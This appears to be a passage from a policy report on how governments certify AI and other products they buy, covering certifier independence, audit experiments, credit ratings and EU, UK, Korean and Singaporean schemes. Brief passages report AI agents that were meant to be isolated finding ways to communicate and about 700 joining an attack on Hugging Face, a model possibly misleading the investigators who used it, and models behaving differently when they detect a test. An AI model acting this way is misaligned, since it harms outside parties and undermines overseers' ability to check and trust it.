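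The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. Monthly assessments would have to double about every eight months to rise from 200 to 2,200 by then. The number of certified assessors was doubling about every ten months, so the forecast was optimistic but not absurd. But the requirement was due to widen two years before then. If a third of the 80,000 companies had bid for a relevant contract in the first year, assessors would have needed to complete 2,200 assessments a month almost immediately.

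Whether companies were already queuing is less clear. Continuum GRC's *The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect* refers to a six-month queue, but the company sells help with compliance and benefits if customers hurry. There seem to be no official figures on waiting times. If each assessment needs three assessors, 200 assessments a month would fill 600 team places, so the average assessor would have joined a team about once every two months. Many assessors may work part-time or live far from their clients, but these figures suggest that slow demand was also holding down the number of certificates. Contractors who doubted that the Pentagon would keep to its date had good reason to wait.

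The Pentagon had enough warning to plan for a shortage of assessors. GAO found in March 2026 that officials had no plan for one beyond waiving the requirement, because they considered a shortage outside their control. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the scheme's purpose, and the Pentagon accepted its recommendation to plan for such risks. Four months later, the Pentagon gave the shortage of assessors as a reason for the suspension.

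FedRAMP had delays too, but its workload was much smaller because one approved cloud service can serve dozens of agencies. Under CMMC, every supplier with controlled information needed a separate assessment. In this respect, certifying a few frontier models would resemble FedRAMP, while certifying every chatbot that agencies build on them would be closer to CMMC.

### What did it cost small suppliers?

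In 2021 the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between about $4,000 and $118,000, depending on its type. Secureframe reports far higher figures from the Small Business Administration, about $593,800 for a company that gets a third-party certificate and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. By these figures, self-assessment saves a company only about a third, apparently because most of the expense is in meeting the requirements and documenting compliance rather than in paying the assessor.

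A small manufacturer that makes a 10 percent profit on its defence sales would need about $1.3 million of those sales a year to recover these costs over three years if it assessed itself, and about $2 million if it hired a private assessor. The suspension would make defence work worthwhile for companies with sales between those two figures. A company with $500,000 of defence sales a year would lose money either way, unless the Pentagon paid more or relaxed the 110 requirements.

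The gap between the two official figures is also hard to explain. PreVeil puts the assessor's fee at $30,000 to $50,000 and consultants' help with the documents at another $40,000 to $70,000, which together are still well under $205,000. PreVeil has an interest too, because it sells software as a cheaper alternative to those consultants. Because the estimates vary so widely, an agency planning an AI scheme should probably run a pilot and publish the actual bills.

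A Senate bill would provide $50 million for grants of up to $100,000 each to small companies and new entrants. That would fund 500 companies if each received the maximum.

### Did small firms leave?

The Department of War says recent data, including reports from the Small Business Administration, confirmed that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out of the defence market. Its announcement doesn't give the number of companies that left or estimate how many would have left without CMMC. Small firms also leave because of slow payment, mergers and the general burden of government contracts.

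The claim is harder to judge because private assessment was not yet the normal requirement. Companies that left before July 2026 may have been reacting to what they expected, to demands from larger contractors, or to the cost of the older security requirements. A company that had never met those requirements might blame CMMC for an expense it had already agreed to in its contract. The Pentagon may still want to keep such a company as a supplier, but the company's departure would be a sign that the scheme was detecting non-compliance.

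The Cyber AB replies that about 80 percent of the assessor firms are small businesses and have met the same standard. But these firms sell cybersecurity, so they should find the requirements easier to meet than a machine shop would. The Cyber AB also concedes that some firms that applied to become assessors failed.

For FedRAMP, it is more useful to ask how many small cloud companies never entered the market. The number of authorisations doesn't show this, because a company that couldn't find an agency sponsor would never appear in the programme's records.

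### Better security or better paperwork?

There is no good published evidence on whether either scheme reduced successful attacks. Testing this for CMMC would require comparing break-ins at certified and uncertified companies of similar size that hold similar information. Even then, companies that got certified early may have been more careful to begin with. The Pentagon could have learned much more by choosing at random which contracts would require certificates first.

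FedRAMP approval has not prevented every serious breach. In 2023, hackers linked to China read email from the State and Commerce departments on Microsoft's Exchange Online, an approved service. A federal review board concluded the following year that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The approval process had not stopped agencies from depending on a company with serious weaknesses. Nobody knows how many other breaches the process prevented, so this one doesn't show that it was useless.

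The Cyber AB found that the most valuable requirements were a second proof of identity at login, limits on what each user can access, network monitoring, and prompt repair of known flaws. An attacker who steals a password gets much less from a company that has all four. The Cyber AB also found that much of the documentation took more work than the reduction in risk justified. Its staff had written risk assessments to fit the wording that assessors looked for.

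Some assessors agree. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI*, a response from a firm that sells these assessments, welcomes the suspension and wants the scheme to rely more on showing that controls work and less on paperwork, while keeping some independent verification. But Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led CMMC in its early years, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

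A certificate's standard can also become outdated quickly. CMMC still uses the second revision of the NIST standard, from 2020, although NIST published a third in May 2024. GAO reports that updating the training and examinations could take up to a year after officials finish the new rules.

The certificate also covers only the protection of information, so a certified factory could still be vulnerable to an attack on the machines that make its parts. Secureframe reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants more attention paid to such attacks. Davies has also criticised the scheme for relying on assessments at a single point in time, which FedRAMP 20x tries to avoid with repeated automated tests.

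### Is the Pentagon extending CMMC to AI?

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write that framework into its purchasing rules. The framework must address risks such as model theft, tampering and training data poisoning. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on its existing schemes and named CMMC, the cybersecurity certification scheme for defence contractors, as an example. The Pentagon was due to give Congress a progress report by mid-June 2026.

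Less than a month after that date, the Pentagon suspended the part of CMMC that used private assessors. The Department of War's announcement doesn't mention the AI framework, and it is unclear how far work on it has progressed. The law doesn't depend on private certification, so the Pentagon could comply through self-assessments or its own inspectors. The Secureframe chronology describes CMMC provisions in both chambers' defence bills for the following year, but these concern the burden on small businesses, not AI.

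If the Pentagon brings back private assessors and adds AI to their work, the assessors could start with the security of model weights. A file of weights needs much the same protection as a confidential drawing, and an assessor can check who can copy it. Detecting poisoned training data takes different skills, which CMMC assessors haven't needed to learn.

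## Can a certifier paid by the developer stay independent?

Cloud companies seeking FedRAMP approval choose and pay their own assessors, as do most companies that want a private certificate. This suits a government, which gets an inspection without paying for one. But assessors know that a company can hire someone else next time if it dislikes the result.

### When does honesty pay?

A certifier that cares only about money will fail a client that deserves to fail if the expected cost of a false pass is greater than the gain from pleasing the client. The expected cost is the chance that the false pass is discovered, multiplied by the future profit the certifier would then lose.

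Suppose a certifier has ten clients, each worth $100,000 a year in profit for the next five years, or $5 million altogether. One client's chatbot fails its tests, and the client will leave unless it gets the certificate anyway. A false pass would save the certifier $500,000. If the false pass were discovered and every client left, the certifier would lose the full $5 million. Refusing the certificate is therefore more profitable on average if the chance of discovery is above 10 percent.

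If all clients are equally valuable to the certifier, this break-even chance is one divided by the number of clients. It is 2 percent for a certifier with 50 clients and 20 percent for one that serves only five leading developers. The break-even chance is higher if the certifier also does other business with the client. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen had approved Enron's misleading accounts and collapsed soon after Enron did.

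Strausz (2004) analyses this trade-off in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*. Certifiers resist bribes more easily when they expect a lot of future work at high fees, so a monopoly can stay honest at a lower fee than several competitors could. Honesty may even require a fee higher than the one that would maximise a monopolist's profit. This is a problem for a government that wants cheap certificates from many competing firms, because those firms would have little future income to lose by taking bribes.

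Strausz assumes that buyers learn a product's true quality once they have used it, and that they never trust a certifier again after one false report. A housing agency would probably notice if its chatbot kept giving the wrong opening hours, but it might never find out that the underlying model would help someone make a nerve agent. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent, the certifier in the example would need more than a hundred equal clients before honesty became more profitable than lying, and there aren't nearly that many frontier developers. Plenty of assessors are honest even when it costs them money, but a purchasing officer can't easily tell which ones.

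### How a mandate can weaken the check

Without a mandate, clients have little reason to keep paying a discredited certifier, but if a government requires the certificate, developers need it to bid, whether or not anyone still trusts it. Suppose 60 percent of the certifier's business would survive a scandal for this reason. The scandal would then cost the certifier $2 million instead of $5 million, and the break-even chance of discovery would rise from 10 to 25 percent.

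| Number of equal clients | Break-even chance if all clients leave | Break-even chance if 60 percent of business stays |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 25 percent |
| 5 | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | A false pass pays even if discovery is certain |

A mandate can also have the opposite effect. If it brings the certifier 20 clients instead of ten, and the government would really stop accepting its certificates after a scandal, the break-even chance falls to 5 percent. The danger comes from guaranteed demand, so a government that requires a certificate should be prepared to do without any one certifier.

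### Why an honest certifier may reveal very little

A certifier can also fail buyers by withholding information, even if it never lies to them. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

Suppose three developers offer systems worth $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 to an agency that can't tell them apart. The agency assumes that a system without a certificate is the worst one. The certifier charges every client the same fee.

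If the certifier publishes each system's true value, the weakest developer gains nothing from certification and won't pay. The middle developer will pay up to $20,000, so the certifier can earn $40,000 by charging that fee to the two stronger developers. A fee of $40,000 would bring in the same amount, because only the strongest developer would pay it. But if the certifier gives all three the same certificate, the agency will pay the average value, $80,000, for any of the systems. Each developer will then pay $20,000 to avoid being taken for the worst, and the certifier will earn $60,000 without helping the agency choose between the systems.

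Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In the example, the strongest developer would pay a rival certifier to publish its true value. So competition may make certificates more informative, but Strausz's model suggests that it makes certifiers less honest. A government can avoid some of this trade-off by deciding what a certificate must disclose, such as failure rates on particular tests.

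*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that nobody needs to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But Lizzeri's result takes quality as given. When quality depends on the producer's effort, certificates have to reveal something, or producers have no reason to make it. This matters for AI because safety takes a lot of work. If the middle developer spent $10,000 making its system as good as the best one, the system's price would rise by less than $7,000 under the uniform certificate.

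Uninformative labels are also common in practice. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two US energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use and expected cost. Certifiers like Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, likewise expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. They find that raising the pass mark above the market's level would make the market more efficient.

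### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Good experimental evidence on assessors and their clients comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's dirtier factories have had to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. The rules looked fairly strict. A firm couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

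Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Proper sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them:

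- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20 percent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. The new system made such false reports about 80 percent less likely. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

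Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Accurate reports put those factories at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, a factory could still pay its auditor on the side. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the rechecks. And random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

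It would be harder to do the same for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and repeat the same measurement, but two competent teams may get different results from the same model because one thought of a better attack. A recheck could therefore more easily show that an AI assessor had skipped or misreported tests than that it had missed a danger. Gujarat also had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model.

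### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds and similar securities by the risk that investors won't get their money back. The company that issues the security usually chooses and pays the agency. During the US housing boom, the agencies gave their top grade, triple-A, to thousands of securities tied to subprime mortgages and collected large fees, as Fortune's *No Franken scare for Moody's* (2010) recounts. They later downgraded many of these securities, and investors lost heavily.

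The agencies had also made bad assumptions about house prices, so fees may not explain the whole failure. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Regulation added to the pressure, because the rules favoured banks and other institutions that held highly rated securities. In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris use a model to show that if this regulatory advantage is large enough, an agency profits more from inflating its ratings than from gathering information. Investors then want the high rating itself, whatever it reveals about risk. A smaller advantage can make ratings either more or less informative.

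The same could happen with an AI certificate. If bidding requires a certificate, an integrator needs a certified model even if it thinks the certificate is worthless. Giving bids with certified models a modest scoring advantage should put less of this pressure on certifiers than requiring certification does.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got credit rating agencies to agree to upfront fees, which issuers had to pay even if they took the job elsewhere. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show that fixed fees can lead a certifier to disclose less. If a certifier with three clients could charge by result, it could publish their true values and charge them nothing, $20,000 and $40,000, for a total of $60,000. If the law requires a single fixed fee, it can earn that much only by being vague about those values. This problem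 disappears if the certifier can't choose what to disclose.

### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star shows that a label may be unreliable when hardly anyone checks the products. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fake manufacturers and submitted 20 imaginary products. They got the label for 15 of them, including a computer monitor approved within 30 minutes and a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme rejected two products and hadn't decided on the other three when the investigation ended. Real companies then contacted two of the fake firms to buy their products. Federal agencies were legally required to buy efficient products with this label or a similar government designation.

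This was mostly a failure of self-declaration, since the programme required independent verification for only 4 of the 20 products. GAO found that the controls worked in two of those four cases, where Energy Star itself had chosen the verifying firm. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the evidence from Gujarat. Energy Star began requiring outside certification for all its products in 2011.

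GAO also cites findings that manufacturers could use a product's computer controls to manipulate its energy tests. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test would pose a more sophisticated version of the same problem.

### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. To sell implants in the EU, PIP needed an outside certifier to approve and regularly check its quality system. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German company.

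TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying far too little medical gel. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

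TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU rules now require certifiers to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

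It is hard to know how much the fees mattered. A certifier that wants to keep a client has a reason not to check the client's invoices, but TÜV Rheinland could also say that nobody had told it to check them. A certifier paid by the government might also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and looked only at the documents PIP chose to show it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could likewise be misled by a developer that keeps tidy records about one model and sells another.

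### Who pays AI's assessors?

California's SB 813 bars fees that depend on the result and requires designated verifiers to report each year any funding changes that affect their independence, according to the text on GovBuddy. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also bans result-based pay for the yearly auditor. The under secretary would set the conflict-of-interest rules for the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers, and GAO would report to Congress every year on how independent those organisations were.

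Neither measure stops developers from choosing their assessors. A fixed fee doesn't depend on this year's result, but whether the assessor is rehired next year may well depend on it. In the example of the ten clients, the client only had to threaten to leave, without offering a bribe or a bonus. The Institute for Law and AI's essay in AI Frontiers calls developers' ability to choose their assessors a "key design flaw" of the laws and bills on independent verification.

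Assessors can refuse payment, as METR does. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI examining how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, because they had far more material than three people could read in that time.

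TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) criticizes an investigation into an attack involving AI agents because the company under investigation also funded the work and supplied the tool. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' messages, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

METR could easily replace the $400,000 in credits, which is less than 1 percent of the funding commitments it recorded over the six months to August. But if it had paid for the credits itself, OpenAI's model would still have done the reading. Using a competitor's model might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to that competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises could have avoided both problems, if it was good enough for the job.

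METR's need for access is a more serious weakness. METR discloses that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions, which reflected badly on OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Still, a non-profit that depends on future invitations is in a similar position to a certifier that depends on future fees. METR deserves credit for admitting this, which many commercial certifiers probably wouldn't do.

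### Taking the choice away from the developer

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign the assessor. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed this for credit ratings. Under his amendment, a board at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have randomly picked the agency to rate each new complex security, according to HousingWire's *Dodd Bill Amendment Will Assign Credit Rating Agencies Deals*. The agencies objected that they would lose their incentive to improve ratings, a complaint that CEPR's *Congress Gets It Right on Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) rejects. A regulator could preserve that incentive by giving more work to agencies with better records, much as auditors in the Gujarat experiment earned more for accuracy.

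Congress weakened the amendment. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the final law told the SEC to study the idea and to set up an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. The law firm Orrick reports that in December 2012 the SEC described three options and recommended a roundtable to discuss them. The SEC held the roundtable the following year but never set up the system.

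The main objection to assigning AI assessors at random is that they are few and have different skills. A random draw could send a specialist in network security to examine a model's internals. If an official matched assessors to developers instead, the official could send a hostile assessor to a company out of favour with the government. A random draw from separate lists for each type of work would reduce this risk, provided that each list had enough names.

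Developers could keep paying for assessments without any of them being a particular assessor's customer if they pooled their fees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, would get started. But the contributors could control the fund together even if none could do so alone. They might contribute less if its assessors embarrassed several of them in the same year. A compulsory levy fixed for several years would be safer, but would need legislation. Pooling also achieves little if each developer still picks its own assessor.

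### Rechecks and revocable licences

The government can make discovery more likely by having a second team recheck some assessments. The certifier with ten clients earns more by being honest if the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. If the second team rechecks one assessment in five and detects half of the false passes among them, the chance is 10 percent, so the government would need to recheck slightly more than one in five. If the certifier had only five clients, the government would need to recheck more than two in five.

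The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order another assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. Developers and verifiers would have to keep the supporting material for at least five years, which would help whoever does the second assessment. But the bill doesn't require regular reassessment of a random sample of findings, so officials might use this power only after something goes wrong.

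Rechecks are expensive, and the second team needs access to the same confidential material as the first. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the second team arrives. Requiring developers to preserve the exact version the first team assessed would solve that problem.

A revocable licence gives the certifier more to lose if it is caught being dishonest, even when a mandate guarantees demand. But the government may not be willing to revoke it. Gujarat's regulator could already decertify dishonest auditors when 29 percent of readings were false passes. A government may also depend on its certifiers too much to remove one. After Andersen's collapse, only four large accounting firms were left to audit most of the biggest companies, so officials had good reason to avoid destroying another. If only two or three organisations can assess a frontier model, revoking one licence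 could leave developers unable to comply with the law. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to impose and therefore a stronger deterrent.

### Mandatory insurance

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers with their own capital at risk would have a stake in accurate assessments.

Insurers can also have a broader interest in safety than their customers. A post on LawAI, the institute's website, gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures most of the neighbourhood takes it into account.

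The main objection is that insurers may not be able to price the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether their claimed safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such controls. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, thought the technology was too much of a "black box".

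These are relatively ordinary risks, and insurers could learn to price them as claims accumulate. Catastrophes are much harder to price. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and experts put its yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is between $10 million and $1 billion a year, and there are no past claims to narrow the range. And if the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has only 1 percent of the damage at stake.

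An insurer that charges too little for a rare disaster can look well run for years. AIG earned steady fees by selling protection against losses on triple-A mortgage securities, until it needed a government rescue in 2008. Developers could shop for a careless insurer much as they could shop for a lenient certifier, so a regulator would have to supervise the insurers too.

Trout (2024) wants the government to cover losses too large for an ordinary insurance policy through a compulsory programme that charges developers according to their risk. Officials would then have to judge each developer's risk themselves, so they would still need trustworthy assessors. Trout also notes that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe.

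Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers might insure one another, as many of the largest US law firms do, which would give each a stake in its rivals' safety. But they would have to share confidential information with competitors, and a single disaster might bankrupt several developers.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments, but could lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. The money would be available when needed, but someone would have to define the disaster precisely, and investors would have as much trouble as insurers estimating its probability.

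Insurance therefore looks more promising for the housing agency's chatbot than for the frontier model underneath it. The agency could also choose the chatbot's assessor itself and pay a fixed fee from the project's budget. If an assessment costs $30,000 and one in five is rechecked at the same price, the agency would spend an average of $36,000 on checking whether the chatbot is safe, or 3.6 percent of a $1 million contract.

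## How do other governments treat AI certificates when they buy?

Few governments outside the United States let an AI certificate decide who wins a public contract. Odisha and Dubai have gone furthest, with a management certificate and a seal for AI companies. In the EU, the UK, South Korea, Singapore and China, certificates have a narrower effect or none:

| Place | Who checks the AI | Effect on who can win a public contract |
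|---|---|---|
| EU | The supplier, for most high-risk uses; a state-designated certifier for some biometric systems and products | From December 2027, suppliers can't legally sell most new high-risk systems that have skipped the required check |
| UK | Private firms, with no recognised professional qualification yet | None so far |
| South Korea | Voluntary certifiers | Agencies must give certified "high-impact" AI preferential consideration |
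| Singapore | The supplier or an outside tester | None under the national testing framework |
| China | The supplier and state bodies | A model that serves the public needs state registration |

### The EU's notified bodies

A notified body is a certifier that an EU country has designated to check products under EU law. Most are private companies, such as TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system.

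The EU's AI Act makes little use of independent certification bodies. Its high-risk systems include AI for listed sensitive uses in eight areas, such as hiring, education and access to public benefits, and AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

In seven of the eight areas, developers assess their own systems without a notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. A company that sells a tool that decides who qualifies for housing assistance, for example, checks the tool itself and signs a declaration that the tool complies.

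The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. A developer may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied either "harmonised" standards (European standards the Commission has officially recognised) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

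A shortage of standards therefore creates work for certifiers of biometric systems. In June 2026 the European standards organisations approved their first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports. It covers a company's quality management, so it probably won't by itself let a biometric developer avoid a notified body. As more standards appear, notified bodies could lose some of these customers.

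AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarifies that adding AI doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warns that a separate reform of medical device law would create exemptions from the AI Act and reduce independent testing. Its members earn money from such tests, but the PIP scandal makes the warning somewhat more credible.

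The Commission can extend notified bodies' role to the other seven areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to handle the work. A shortage of certifiers could keep self-assessment in place even if it worked badly.

A notified body must also specify which kinds of AI it can assess. The European Union now has separate codes for systems that process images, text or sound, for generative AI, and for emerging types such as AI agents, so a body with expertise in X-ray software can't automatically certify a chatbot.

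#### An assessor the developer doesn't choose

The 2026 amendments also partly address the problem of developers choosing their own assessors. If the same company makes a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the EU's AI Office is now responsible for any third-party assessment the system needs. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly.

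This resembles the Gujarat experiment, in which factories no longer picked their auditors. But it will apply to few systems, because most listed uses don't need a third-party assessment and the rule largely leaves out AI in regulated products. It will mostly affect biometric systems built by the large model developers.

### No certificate for general-purpose models

Notified bodies don't certify general-purpose models. CSIS points out that the text of the AI Act doesn't require third-party evaluation of frontier models. Developers of the most capable models can instead sign a code of practice, in which they agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one.

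A purchasing officer can check whether a developer has signed a code of practice, but signing is a promise about future conduct, and nobody has certified that the model meets a standard. The European Union says such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a developer complies with the AI Act.

*Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a paper that the German testers' association TÜV-Verband wrote with TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent tests of frontier models and a binding international safety framework. The association's members would be obvious candidates to do the testing.

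### The EU's new timetable

Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026, because the standards and the national authorities that designate certifiers were late. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

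The rules now apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws can assess AI in those products in the meantime, if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

A supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same design without new certification. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on August 2, 2030 at the latest.

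In 2029, a city could therefore legally buy a face-recognition system that no notified body has examined. This may not happen often, since few AI suppliers leave a product unchanged for two years. The city could also ask for an independent assessment in its tender, as long as it accepted equivalent proof.

### Why the UK began with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers the people and firms that assess AI but excludes the certification of AI products. The government counted 524 companies selling AI assurance (testing, auditing and related advice) but couldn't tell how good their work was. Together, these companies employed about 12,500 people and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024.

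It considered three remedies: a professional qualification or register for individual assessors, a quality mark for particular methods such as bias audits, and accreditation of whole firms. It chose to start with individual assessors.

Accrediting firms requires standards to assess them against. General standards would be hard to write because firms offer such different services, and ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* identifies the small number and limited scope of existing standards as the main drawback of accreditation. A quality mark for methods could also suggest that experts agree on the right method when they don't, and it could be slow and expensive to obtain. The UK government cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred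 many firms.

A code of ethics and a list of skills can apply to people who use different methods, and they don't go out of date whenever a test does. They are a reasonable place to start, but they don't solve the problem of who pays the auditors. Gujarat's audit teams also needed certification, but that didn't stop false readings while factories chose and paid the teams.

#### What the UK has delivered

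The roadmap promised a consortium to build the profession, and ministers announced it nine months later, in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the members include the national accreditation body (UKAS), the certifier BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that it leads a group that advises the consortium.

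In its first year the consortium is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that assessors need from the companies they assess. techUK's *One year on* describes work on all three as still under way. The consortium is also working on a registration process. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026.

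UKAS has separately been developing accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. This work is the only part of the UK effort that could already help a supplier obtain an accredited certificate.

None of this changes who can win a British public contract yet. But the government already uses a security certificate this way. Since 2014 it has required suppliers on many contracts that involve personal data to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, or show equivalent controls. Once there is a register of AI assessors, a buyer could start by asking for a report signed by a registered assessor.

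### South Korea's preference for certified AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, links certification to public purchasing more directly than any EU or British law on AI. Article 30 lets the science ministry support private bodies that test and certify the safety and reliability of AI. Certification is voluntary, but developers of "high-impact" AI must try to obtain it. High-impact uses include health care, hiring, loans and eligibility for public services.

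A public agency that wants to use high-impact AI must give preferential consideration to products and services that have been tested or certified. Article 35 creates a similar preference for those whose effect on basic rights has been assessed.

The Act doesn't set the size of this preference. One agency could give a certificate 10 points out of 100, and another could use it only to break ties. An official who considered the certificate and then bought a cheaper uncertified product would arguably have complied. The preference covers only high-impact uses, so it would probably apply to a tool that decides who gets housing assistance but not to a chatbot that gives opening hours.

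South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, which writes technical standards and tests products, has offered a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI since 2023. It also issues the country's "Good Software" mark, which already helps small companies sell to public bodies. If purchasing offices treat the AI certificate the same way, it could soon become valuable to suppliers. But the country's AI law is less than a year old, so it is too early to know whether they will.

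### Singapore's tests without a pass mark

Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022 as a framework and a set of software tools for testing AI. It covers 11 principles, including fairness, safety and transparency. A company answers questions about its processes, runs technical tests and gets a report. It can do all this itself, and there is no pass mark, so the result is an evaluation rather than a certificate. A purchasing officer can read the report but can't exclude a bidder for failing AI Verify.

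In 2025, Singapore matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI. It wanted to learn how to test whole applications and to help create a market for such tests. The testing firms didn't need accreditation to take part.

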